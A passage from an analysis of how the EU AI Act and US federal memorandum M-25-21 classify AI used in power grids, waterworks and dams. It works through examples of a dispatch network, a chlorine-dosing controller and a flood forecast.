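An operator can put a conventional program between the neural network and the power plants to check each proposed dispatch against the line limits. The program would reject a proposal to send 84 MW over a line with an 80 MW limit, and the ordinary solver would then calculate the correct dispatch. This check prevents the overload but does not guarantee the cheapest dispatch. If the neural network proposed 70 MW from plant A and 80 MW from plant B, the program would accept the proposal even though it would cost €5,400 an hour, €300 more than necessary.

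A closer combination uses the network's answer as the starting point for an optimiser. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, begin with a simplified linear version of the dispatch problem. A neural network predicts how to correct the plants' outputs, and an optimiser then turns the corrected outputs into a solution to the full problem. During training, the network learns to reduce the difference between its proposal and the optimiser's solution. In the example, the optimiser would move the outputs from 84 and 66 MW back to 80 and 70 MW, a difference of 4 MW at each plant.

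Chen and colleagues obtained answers 40 times faster with this method. The average violation of limits was on the order of 0.0001, and the cost was within 1% of the optimum. A fortyfold speedup would cut a two-minute calculation to three seconds, which matters to an operator who has to repeat it whenever demand changes or a line fails.

The argument for exclusion is stronger when an optimiser always produces the final dispatch than when the network's output only has to pass a simple check. In the first design, the network only saves computing time, and paragraph 42 fits well because it mentions learned "search strategies". In the second, the network produces the final dispatch in every case that passes the check, including the accepted dispatch of 70 and 80 MW.

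Even the closer combination may not take the whole system outside the Act. Under paragraph 61 of the guidelines, the assessment depends on a system's specific architecture and functionality. Poretschkin assumes that the component with the highest level of inference sets the level for the whole system, and Data Protection Report doubts that the exclusion would apply where a system combines optimisation with other techniques. The conventional optimiser may itself be AI under paragraph 39. In that case, moving the final decision from the network to the optimiser would make the grid safer, but the system would still meet the definition.

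### The dispute over established methods

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised the guidelines five days after the definition took effect. According to ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), paragraph 42 of the guidelines contradicts recital 12. The recital says an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three should be enough. But paragraph 42 describes models that can infer but "do not transcend" basic data processing. The Commission kept this passage when it adopted the final version in July.

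The Commission could answer that the recital describes how AI systems infer, and that a system which infers only narrowly is not an AI system. This avoids a strict contradiction. But Article 3(1) requires a system to infer without setting a minimum amount, so the Commission has added a threshold that the legislators did not write. Poretschkin also finds the paragraph confusing because training almost any model is itself an optimisation problem, in which software adjusts the model's numbers to minimise its errors. An exclusion for mathematical optimisation could therefore cover most of machine learning unless something else limits it.

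The ICCL also objects that neither the age of a method nor its performance shows whether it is AI. It reads paragraph 42 as excluding logistic regression only when the method helps another optimisation process. On that reading, logistic regression would still be AI if a public body used it to decide who receives benefits.

There is a practical case for leaving out long-established methods. Data Protection Report suggests the Act may aim at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Engineers have used regression for decades and know many of the ways it fails, and an inspector can read its coefficients. Including every such model would also revive the objection that the 2021 annex made the law cover ordinary software.

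Credit scoring shows how this approach could treat similar systems differently. The Act lists it as a high-risk use, and lenders often do it with logistic regression. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers. In one, software chose the cut-off points and the variables. In the other, people chose them and the software only fitted the final coefficients. The first was at Level 3 and the second at Level 1, so a strict reading of paragraph 42 could cover the first and exclude the second. Yet they ranked borrowers almost equally well, scoring 0.852 and 0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

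The argument from long experience applies only weakly to the dispatch network. Engineers know how conventional solvers behave, and a solver can usually report that it has failed to find a feasible answer. A neural network without a check returns an incorrect dispatch, such as 84 and 66 MW, in the same form as a correct one. Its weights are also much harder to inspect than the coefficients of a regression.

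Article 10 of the amended Act sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. For systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", the 2026 regulation applies those requirements only to the data used for testing. The binding text therefore covers AI systems that involve no training, and a hand-written optimiser could be one. Whether either dispatch system is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. If both were high-risk, the optimiser's provider would have to show that its test cases were adequate. The network's provider would also have to show that its training data was adequate, including that it contained enough hours when the line from plant A was full.

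## The EU safety component test for water and electricity supply

A system that meets the EU's definition of AI must satisfy the AI Act's full safety, documentation and oversight requirements only if it is high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law requires a third party to assess, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if Annex III lists its intended purpose. The neural network that dispatches power plants is not a product of that kind, so whether the full requirements apply to it depends on Annex III.

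Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The limit to safety components excludes most of the software a utility runs. For example, it excludes a machine-learning program that sorts a water utility's customer complaints, because nobody's safety depends on it. Software that controls pumps, monitors pressure or forecasts demand is harder to classify.

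### A monitor and a main controller under recital 55

Recital 55 of the Act describes a safety component of infrastructure as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health, safety and property, but is "not necessary in order for the system to function" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 55*). Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure.

Suppose a town's water company uses one learned system to set the speed of its pumps and another to watch the pressure and warn of a possible burst. Water would stop flowing without the pump controller but not without the monitor, so under a literal reading of the recital, only the monitor is a safety component. Yet the pump controller can burst a pipe by running the pumps too hard, while the monitor can only fail to detect a problem.

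The wording may come from the European Parliament. Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure* reports that, during the negotiations, members were working on a proposal to separate management systems from safety components. Engineers similarly keep safety instrumented systems apart from ordinary controls. One reason to give protective equipment special attention is that a fault in an alarm can stay hidden until an emergency, while a fault in a pump controller usually shows up in daily use.

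But Article 3(14) of the Act defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property, and it does not require that the infrastructure be able to run without them. A recital cannot override an article, and a court could also read the recital's wording as a description of typical safety components, in which case it would not exclude a controller that the infrastructure needs to run.

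The European Commission does not treat the phrase as a strict condition either. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give examples for each kind of infrastructure. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, although traffic lights need some controller to work. The Commission also includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, and compares it to an emergency button because the bridges can operate without it. It excludes a system that analyses traffic flow, partly because "Traffic systems can function without it". The infrastructure's ability to operate without the system counts towards high-risk status in the bridge example and against it in the traffic-flow example, so it can't be what decides the classification.

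### The 2026 amendments

The amending regulation that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 makes the exclusion of main controllers even harder to defend. Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function (the purpose limb) or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property (the failure limb). Both limbs were in the original Act. The amendment defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The legislators explained that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

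They also added three paragraphs to Article 6, the last of which concerns only products. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its only role is to assist users, improve performance or efficiency, automate tasks, add convenience or control quality, in ways unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) limits that exclusion by making any AI system a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety".

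Suppose a water company trains a program to fill its tanks when electricity is cheap. Article 6(1a) excludes the program if a bad schedule would only raise the bill. But if a bad schedule could empty the tank that supplies the town's fire hydrants, the program is a safety component under Article 6(1b), even if the company calls it an optimiser. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the part of the test that concerns failure can capture systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

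The products part of the European Commission's draft gives a similar example, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The system is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, even though efficiency is not a safety function. A system that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean discomfort or a higher bill. The provider (the company that develops or markets the system) has a lot of control over the purpose limb because it writes the instructions and sales material. It has less control over the failure limb, which depends on what the system can do when it goes wrong.

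Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) probably apply to infrastructure as well as products. Article 6(1a) begins "For the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1 of this Article", and paragraph 1 is the rule on products. The word "including" would be pointless if the exclusion applied only to that rule. Article 6(1b) doesn't repeat those words, but as an exception to Article 6(1a) it should apply just as widely. The definition of a safety component still fits infrastructure imperfectly, because Article 3(14) defines it as part of "a product or of an AI system", and a water network is neither. A court would probably apply the definition anyway, because Annex III uses the defined term for water and electricity supply.

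The amended definition took effect on 27 July 2026 because the Act's chapter of definitions already applied. The new paragraphs of Article 6 apply with the rest of the rules on high-risk systems, which start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

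### Direct protection in the draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the legislators adopted the amendments. For infrastructure, the European Commission requires an AI system to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, against risks that would physically harm people or damage property. It treats a system as a safety component "only if" the system performs at least one of six functions:

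- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm;
- detecting a need for maintenance, where neglect may directly lead to such harm;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour;
- controlling or limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure works;
- reducing the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

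Systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise are outside, and so are systems used solely for cybersecurity.

All six functions are purposes, so the words "only if" remove the failure test for infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(14), which has always contained both a purpose test and a failure test, or with the new Article 6(1b). It also means, oddly, that the draft treats the efficiency program in a household boiler as a safety component if its failure could start a fire, but does not treat a pump optimiser at a waterworks as one even if its failure could burst a main. The guidelines do not bind as the Act's text does, so the pump optimiser's provider would be unwise to rely on them.

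The Commission also tells providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. For the dispatch network that overloaded a power line, the backup is the line's protection relay. The relay would prevent heat damage, which counts against calling the network a safety component, but it would do so only by cutting power to much of the city. Whether the network is high-risk then depends on whether a power cut endangers health and safety. Recital 55 supports the view that it can, because it justifies regulating these systems partly by the risks to life and health "at large scale". The Commission does not specify how reliable a backup must be, or how independent it must be of the AI system.

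Its examples show how narrow the category is. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats them in a searchable list.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewer overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions; guarding the site with cameras, radar and drones | Forecasting demand; warning of outages; forecasting imbalances; checking photographs of new meters |
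| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrolling a plant with robots that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; translating between drivers and the control centre | Analysing traffic flow |

The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions. The exclusion is reasonable if operators check the forecast against live measurements and those other systems work.

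Two of the electricity examples describe nearly the same software. An AI system that detects anomalies in a grid's operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then only enriches the operator's decision. How soon the output is used does not seem to explain the difference. The Commission suggests that the excluded detector's output could guide future improvements, but it also excludes a system that warns the control centre of an imminent outage, which is a matter of grid stability at that moment.

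People make the decision in both cases, so human involvement does not explain the difference either. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission rejects human involvement as a reason to exclude a system from Annex III. A person's involvement does not change what a system is for, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The European Commission excludes the outage-warning system because it is only one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. The Commission adds that a false warning creates no outage, but it overlooks the possibility that the system misses a failing transformer and an operator who has learned to rely on it doesn't move the load in time. The Commission does count a missed detection against the bridge system, where it could leave people on a structure about to collapse. Its chapter on products lists both false negatives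 and false positives as kinds of failure.

The Commission excludes the forecast of grid imbalances because it finds no direct link to harm, though it accepts that an error could affect grid stability and lead to "malfunctioning in electricity supply". It classifies the translation tool as high-risk because the tool contributes to the safety of public transport. These decisions apply different standards of directness, since a mistranslation also harms nobody until a driver acts on it.

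The guidelines may change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the European Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. In September the Commission still referred to "draft Guidelines" on its page of examples. The draft uses the new dates, which the legislators had agreed politically on 7 May, and its description of a safety function closely matches the amendment. But it quotes the old Article 3(14), and its infrastructure chapter does not allow for Article 6(1b). To follow the amended Act, the final version would have to add the failure limb to that chapter, which could bring the pump optimiser and perhaps the imbalance forecast into the high-risk category.

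### The critical entity condition

The draft also contains an operator test. The European Commission would treat an AI system in infrastructure as high-risk only if the organisation using it is one that a member state has identified as an essential service provider under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. These organisations include large water suppliers and grid operators. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the same system would therefore fall outside this high-risk category if another organisation ran it.

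The services covered are broad. "Supply of water" includes collecting, treating and disposing of waste water, so a machine-learning version of the Chinese city's sewage pump controls could be high-risk in Europe. The electricity services range from generation and transmission to storage and market operation. The Commission leaves out AI safety components in nuclear energy production because the directive excludes the nuclear parts of a power station. The station's electrical equipment could still be covered.

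The condition has practical appeal because it concentrates the duties where a failure would affect the most people and spares a village water cooperative the paperwork. Its legal basis is weaker. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), from the AI compliance software company Modulos, argues that the condition is not obviously part of Article 3(62), the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. That article relies on the directive's definition, which the Commission also uses and which covers assets and networks necessary for an essential service. A treatment works can be necessary for a town's water even if its owner is not on a government's list.

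A supplier may not be able to find out whether its customer is on the list, because the customer's status may be confidential. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends before it sells the system, but the condition depends on who buys it. The Commission says suppliers can build to the high-risk standard for every customer. Alternatively, a critical operator can require compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status. A grid operator that buys from many suppliers could put this requirement in its standard terms. An operator outside the list has no legal need to require compliance and may get a cheaper product.

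For utilities, the draft therefore means fewer duties but some legal risk. McCann FitzGerald advise infrastructure operators to use the postponement to prepare. In May 2026, Modulos noted that many utilities had not yet been designated, so point 2 could cover few systems in practice. But they were more critical than McCann FitzGerald of relying on the draft, and warned that a national authority could apply the Act's own wording and classify a system as high-risk even though its provider had used the draft to exclude it.

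### A chlorine-dosing controller

Waterworks add chlorine to kill germs, and some of it must survive the journey through the pipes to keep the water safe. Organic matter in the water uses up part of the dose. Leaving out the gradual decay of chlorine over time, the amount that remains is

$$\text{residual} = \text{dose} - \text{demand}$$

where demand is the amount used up. Suppose a water company wants a residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre, and demand is normally 0.7. An engineer writes a rule that always adds 1.2 milligrams per litre, and the dosing pump speeds up and slows down with the flow of water. After a storm washes soil into the reservoir, demand rises to 1.1 and the residual falls to 0.1.

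The company could instead train a neural network on several years of records to predict demand from the water's temperature, cloudiness and flow, and then add 0.5 to the prediction to set the dose. If the network correctly predicts a demand of 1.1 after the storm, the dose is 1.6 and the residual stays at 0.5. If the storm is unlike any in the records and the network predicts 0.6, the dose is only 1.1, so all the chlorine is used up and germs can survive in the pipes.

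The learned controller performs better than the rule-based one in storms like those in its training data and worse in unfamiliar storms. Both can supply unsafe water, but the AI Act's definition of AI distinguishes between them.

| Test | Fixed dose | Learned dose |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI, Article 3(1) | Fails | Passes |
| Listed sector, Annex III point 2 | Not reached | Passes |
| Purpose limb, Article 3(14) | Not reached | Passes if the intended purpose is disinfection |
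| Failure limb, Articles 3(14) and 6(1b) | Not reached | Passes, unless a backup removes the danger |
| Direct protection, draft guidelines | Not reached | Fails on a literal reading |
| Critical entity, draft guidelines | Not reached | Depends on the water company |

The fixed controller does not meet the legal definition of AI because people wrote its whole rule. AI law therefore does not cover it, even though it would meet the failure limb of the safety component test as easily as the learned controller. This gap is specific to AI law. EU drinking-water rules govern the quality of the water whichever controller sets the dose, and a critical operator's duties under the resilience directive do not depend on the technique the controller uses.

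The provider might try to avoid the purpose limb by marketing the learned controller as a way to save on chemicals. Article 6(1a) would not help, because a system that sets how much disinfectant people's water contains is not used solely for non-safety purposes. Even if a court accepted the provider's description, Article 6(1b) would still apply because a wrong dose can endanger people's health.

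Recital 55 gives the provider a slightly better argument. Water would still flow without chlorine, but the works could not do its job of supplying safe drinking water, so the controller is arguably necessary for the system to function. The company's separate chlorine alarm is not necessary in this sense, so if it also uses AI, it fits the recital's description of a safety component well. The objections to excluding a necessary pump controller also apply to the chlorine controller, and a wrong dose endangers health more directly than a wrong pump speed.

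The European Commission's draft guidelines require a safety component to prevent harm to people by protecting the infrastructure. Recital 55 would also accept a system that protects people's health directly. Read strictly, the Commission's test excludes a chlorine controller, because unsafe water can make thousands of people ill without damaging a pipe. But the Commission does not apply the test this strictly in its own examples, which include predicting a sewer overflow that affects drinking water. This prediction mainly protects the people who drink the water. The learned controller is similar enough that the Commission would probably count it as a safety component too.

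A backup could change the result. Suppose a fixed rule closes the outlet valve whenever a downstream sensor measures a chlorine residual below 0.2. If the valve closes in time, the network's error interrupts the supply but does not poison anyone. The provider could argue that the network's failure therefore does not endanger health. If that argument succeeded, the AI Act would impose no high-risk duties on the network, and it would impose none on the valve because a fixed rule is not AI. The backup may be good engineering, but safety would depend on a sensor and a valve that the Act does not require anyone to test.

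A provider might also claim the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some listed systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expect this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects people does more than procedural or preparatory work. So if a designated critical entity runs the controller without an adequate backup, the learned version is probably high-risk.

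### What the operator and the supplier would owe

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for the system itself, and the provider has to meet them before selling it.

| Article | Subject | What it could mean for the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify how the dose can go wrong, and keep reviewing this throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Show that the records include enough storms, cold spells and sensor faults |
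| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design and the test results |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Log events automatically |
| 13 | Instructions | Tell the water company in which conditions the predictions become unreliable |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let staff see the dose, override it and stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State the expected error, and withstand faults and attacks |

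When the network predicts 0.6 instead of 1.1, Article 14 helps only if someone on duty can tell that the prediction is wrong. The dose of 1.1 would look ordinary on a screen. Displaying the measured residual as well would reveal the error, though perhaps only after treated water has entered the pipes.

The provider also runs a quality management system and checks its own compliance. No outside body has to inspect a water or electricity system under Annex III. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that only biometric systems, among the Annex III uses, currently involve such bodies. The provider registers the controller in a national register, while most other high-risk systems go into an EU database. Because of this exception for infrastructure, which *Modulos* mentions only in passing, the public may not be able to look up which waterworks use learned control.

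Article 26 requires the water company, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the controller, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. The company does not have to assess the controller's effect on fundamental rights, which Article 27 requires of public bodies for most other Annex III uses.

According to Modulos, a company can unintentionally take on the provider's duties by changing an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the water company bought a general forecasting tool and connected it to the dosing pump, the company would have to produce the documentation and test results itself.

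According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the resilience directive already gives critical entities 24 hours to report an incident that disrupts essential services. The AI Act would require a further report only for violations of fundamental rights, for example if an AI system managing the power supply discriminated against low-income areas.

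### Plant that lasts for decades

Waterworks and substations often keep control equipment for decades, so how the rules treat existing systems may matter more than when they start. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market or in use before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. For infrastructure, they take effect on 2 December 2027.

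The exemption covers a whole type and model. According to the recitals to the 2026 regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A supplier that sells its first learned chlorine controller in November 2027 could therefore sell the same model to another waterworks in 2040, while a competitor that brings out a similar controller in January 2028 would have to comply from the first sale.

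The rule protects operators from having to rebuild equipment that was lawful when they bought it. It also gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design even when a better one is available. The regulation does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If the water company retrains the neural network every spring on the past year's records, the network's structure stays the same but the doses it sets change. A provider could argue that the design includes the retraining, while an authority could answer that a network with new weights may fail in storms that the old one handled.

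Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. If a city's own water department bought the controller in 2027, it would have less than three years from the cut-off to document and test it. A private company that bought the same controller on the same day could run it unchanged until it wore out, without having to comply.

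## US federal rules for agencies that run dams, grids and hospitals

The EU's AI Act can apply to any utility, public or private, but the nearest US federal equivalent applies only to the government's own agencies. Some of these agencies run very large installations. The Bureau of Reclamation operates dams across the western states, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the Bonneville Power Administration supply electricity to millions of people, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national hospital system.

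### Two definitions from Congress

US presidents and their budget office have used different statutory definitions of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and President Trump's of January 2025 use the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Trump revoked the Biden order in his first AI-related action after returning to office, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on using AI, takes its definition from section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, its page on its own AI systems, lists the five parts of that definition.

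| Element | 2020 act, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | 2019 act, section 238(g) |
|---|---|---|
| What can be AI | A machine-based system | An artificial system in software, hardware or another form, or a set of techniques |
| Goals | Objectives that people define | Mentioned only for systems that act rationally |
| What it does | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances, solves tasks that need human-like abilities, thinks or acts like a human, or acts rationally |
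| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | None required |
| Method | Turns perceptions into models automatically and uses the models to formulate options | Learning, planning and reasoning, among others |
| Human role | Supplies some of the inputs | Little oversight, in one part only |
| Structure | One description | Five descriptions, any of which is enough |

The 2020 act's definition of AI begins with almost the same words as the OECD's 2019 definition, which could cover a float switch. The act then describes how AI systems build and use models, and a lawyer could rely on that passage to exclude the switch because it has no model.

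Section 238(g) is harder to narrow. One of its five parts covers artificial systems that work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" with little human oversight. The fixed-level program at the Chinese pumping station and the scheme that disconnected more than a million British customers in 2019 both fit this description, though neither learns or plans. The pumping program fits because it responds to unpredictable storms and nobody approves each pump start.

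### Human-written rules under M-25-21

OMB's current instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB's director signed on 3 April 2025. The memorandum adopts section 238(g) and adds four points on how to read it:

- AI includes machine learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI.
- AI does not include "systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".
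- No system is too simple to count, however few parameters it has or however little data trained it.
- A system can count whether or not it is autonomous, and whether or not people oversee it.

The exclusion for human-defined rules takes the pump program and the British disconnection scheme out of the definition of AI, although both fit the statute's wording. Without the exclusion, agencies might have to report every thermostat in every federal building. But the exclusion also leaves out a fixed-rule controller at a federal dam, even if it is dangerous.

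The exclusion depends on the word "only". If reinforcement learning sets even some of a PID controller's gains, as at the Romanian reservoir, people have not defined all of the controller's behaviour, so it counts as AI. It is less clear whether the hand-built predictive sewer controller counts. Section 238(g) mentions planning, which describes the controller well, but people wrote its model, goal and limits, so an agency could reasonably decide that human-defined rules determine everything it does.

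The memorandum treats simple learned systems more strictly than the European Commission's guidelines do. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to past records to predict the flow into a reservoir from snow depth. That line counts as AI in a US agency, even though it has only two parameters, but a provider in Europe could argue that it is a basic prediction method outside the definition.

M-25-21 also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what "the system" is. Its requirements apply to the functions that implement or rely on AI, rather than to the whole information system around them. At a federal pumping station that uses a language model, they would cover the model's proposals and the resulting pump commands, but not the old water-level rule that takes over when a proposal fails its check.

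### Federal agencies and everyone else

The operator test is whether the body using the AI is a federal agency. The memorandum's definition of an agency includes independent regulators and government corporations such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. It leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defence research. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

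Private utilities, city water departments and private hospitals have no duties under M-25-21. If Reclamation and a private company used the same learned controller at two dams, only Reclamation would have to follow the memorandum. The company would still have to follow any rules that apply regardless of technique, such as the mandatory standards for the power grid. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so people living below Reclamation's dam could not use it to sue.

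A June 2026 executive order concerns private AI developers, but it deals with government access to frontier models before release and does not cover plant controllers.

### A flood forecast and the "principal basis" test

An agency's heavier duties apply only to high-impact AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several interests, including human health and safety, critical infrastructure and public safety.

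Consider a federal dam before a flood. The operators must release enough water to keep the lake from overfilling. If *I* is the average inflow in cubic metres a second, *S* is the spare room in the lake in cubic metres, and *T* is the length of the storm in seconds, the average release *R* must be at least

$$R = I - \frac{S}{T}$$

Suppose the lake has room for 40 million cubic metres and the storm lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds. The lake can absorb about 463 cubic metres a second. If a neural network forecasts an average inflow of 700 cubic metres a second, the operators need to release only 237. If the actual inflow is 1,000, they should have released 537. If they release only 237, the lake would gain about 66 million cubic metres, 26 million more than it can hold, unless someone noticed in time and opened the gates further.

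If the operators rely on this forecast alone, it is a principal basis for an action that affects public safety. People set the gates, but under M-25-21 AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If the operators also consult a weather service's forecast and upstream gauges, the agency can argue that the neural network is only one input. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, but it does not specify how much weight an input must carry to qualify.

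A learned controller that opens a dam's gates itself is a much clearer case, because its output is the action. The test doesn't apply to a fixed rule that opens the gates at a set lake level, because such a rule falls outside the legal definition of AI.

M-25-21 lists AI uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. For infrastructure, these include safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, movements of industrial equipment that could seriously injure people, and the design or testing of public works whose failure would be a significant safety risk. For hospitals, they include diagnosis, patient risk assessment, treatment and the medically relevant functions of medical devices.

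The presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. Controlling a spillway counts as serious enough under the presumption, but the agency can still decide that the forecast carried too little weight to be a principal basis. An official who decides this must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the decision.

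The previous memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. Its definition of rights-impacting AI already used the phrase "principal basis", as Langevin explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). Brookings reports, however, that agencies in 2024 had to give details of AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The flood forecast could meet that wording even if it were only one of several inputs.

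Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the current test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it is easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for it. That is true, but a test that asked only whether AI was part of a decision would apply the full duties to any forecast that operators routinely looked at, even one they usually ignored. M-25-21 acknowledges that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but limits the minimum practices to AI that carries more weight.

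### Testing, pilots and waivers

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. During use, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, it must also offer affected people a review or appeal and let users and the public comment.

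Testing the flood forecast could mean running its neural network on past storms left out of the training data. Monitoring could show that rain is running off faster than the network predicts because of a wildfire upstream. An appeal is useful to a veteran whose claim was rejected, but it would not help a household after a flood.

The requirement for human oversight allows for equipment that must act faster than a person can. In a footnote, Vought gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to prevent harm immediately, making it impractical to wait for human approval. The agency must still decide who is accountable for the mechanism and how to oversee it.

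An agency can avoid some or all of these practices through a pilot or a waiver. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People who interact with the AI during the pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", though a town below a dam would not be able to. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding, in a written risk assessment, that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and recertify it every year.

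Langevin's main concern is that agencies with very different resources design their own procedures. M-24-10 required continuous monitoring and public notice in plain language. M-25-21 lets agencies decide how often to reassess and only encourages them to consult the public.

### What the 2025 inventories contain

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires them to list uses that are in development, being piloted, in operation or recently retired, and any use they are unsure about. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so is most basic and applied research. Agencies may leave an entry out of the public version if the law protects it from disclosure, so the public inventory could omit AI used in a power station's controls.

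The combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 (12%) are high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. VA accounts for 215 of the 445. FedScoop found that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they classified 175 as high-impact in 2025 and 32 as not high-impact. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. This suggests that the new test has excluded some systems but still covers many others.

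An agency may label a system high-impact without having followed the required practices. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. This could mean that safeguards were missing or that forms were incomplete. FedScoop reports that some agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around the April deadline, when agencies had to comply or stop using those systems.

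Outsiders can sometimes infer little from an agency's entry. The Energy Department uses Dataminr software to report incidents around nuclear security sites and other locations. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* notes that the department's entry for the software contains no information on reducing risk. Emergency services are on the list of presumed high-impact uses, but OMB requires this information only for deployed systems that the agency has classified as high-impact. The blank could mean that the department decided the software was not high-impact or that it left the entry incomplete.

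The inventories also cannot measure the definitional gap, because controllers that follow only human-written rules do not appear in them.

### Dams and power grids

According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory*, the Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Reclamation, has no high-impact AI. Yet Reclamation uses AI to predict water supplies. An older departmental inventory includes PyForecast, the bureau's own forecasting software, which uses statistical and machine-learning methods. Yachnin (2025), in *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*, reported a $680,000 contract with Upstream Tech for a pilot that forecasts flows into western reservoirs over ten days.

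Some of these forecasts resemble the flood example. *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions*, a poster by the vendor Upstream Tech, covers 20 sites. It describes flood control at Folsom Lake in California and power scheduling at Lake Estes in Colorado as operational uses.

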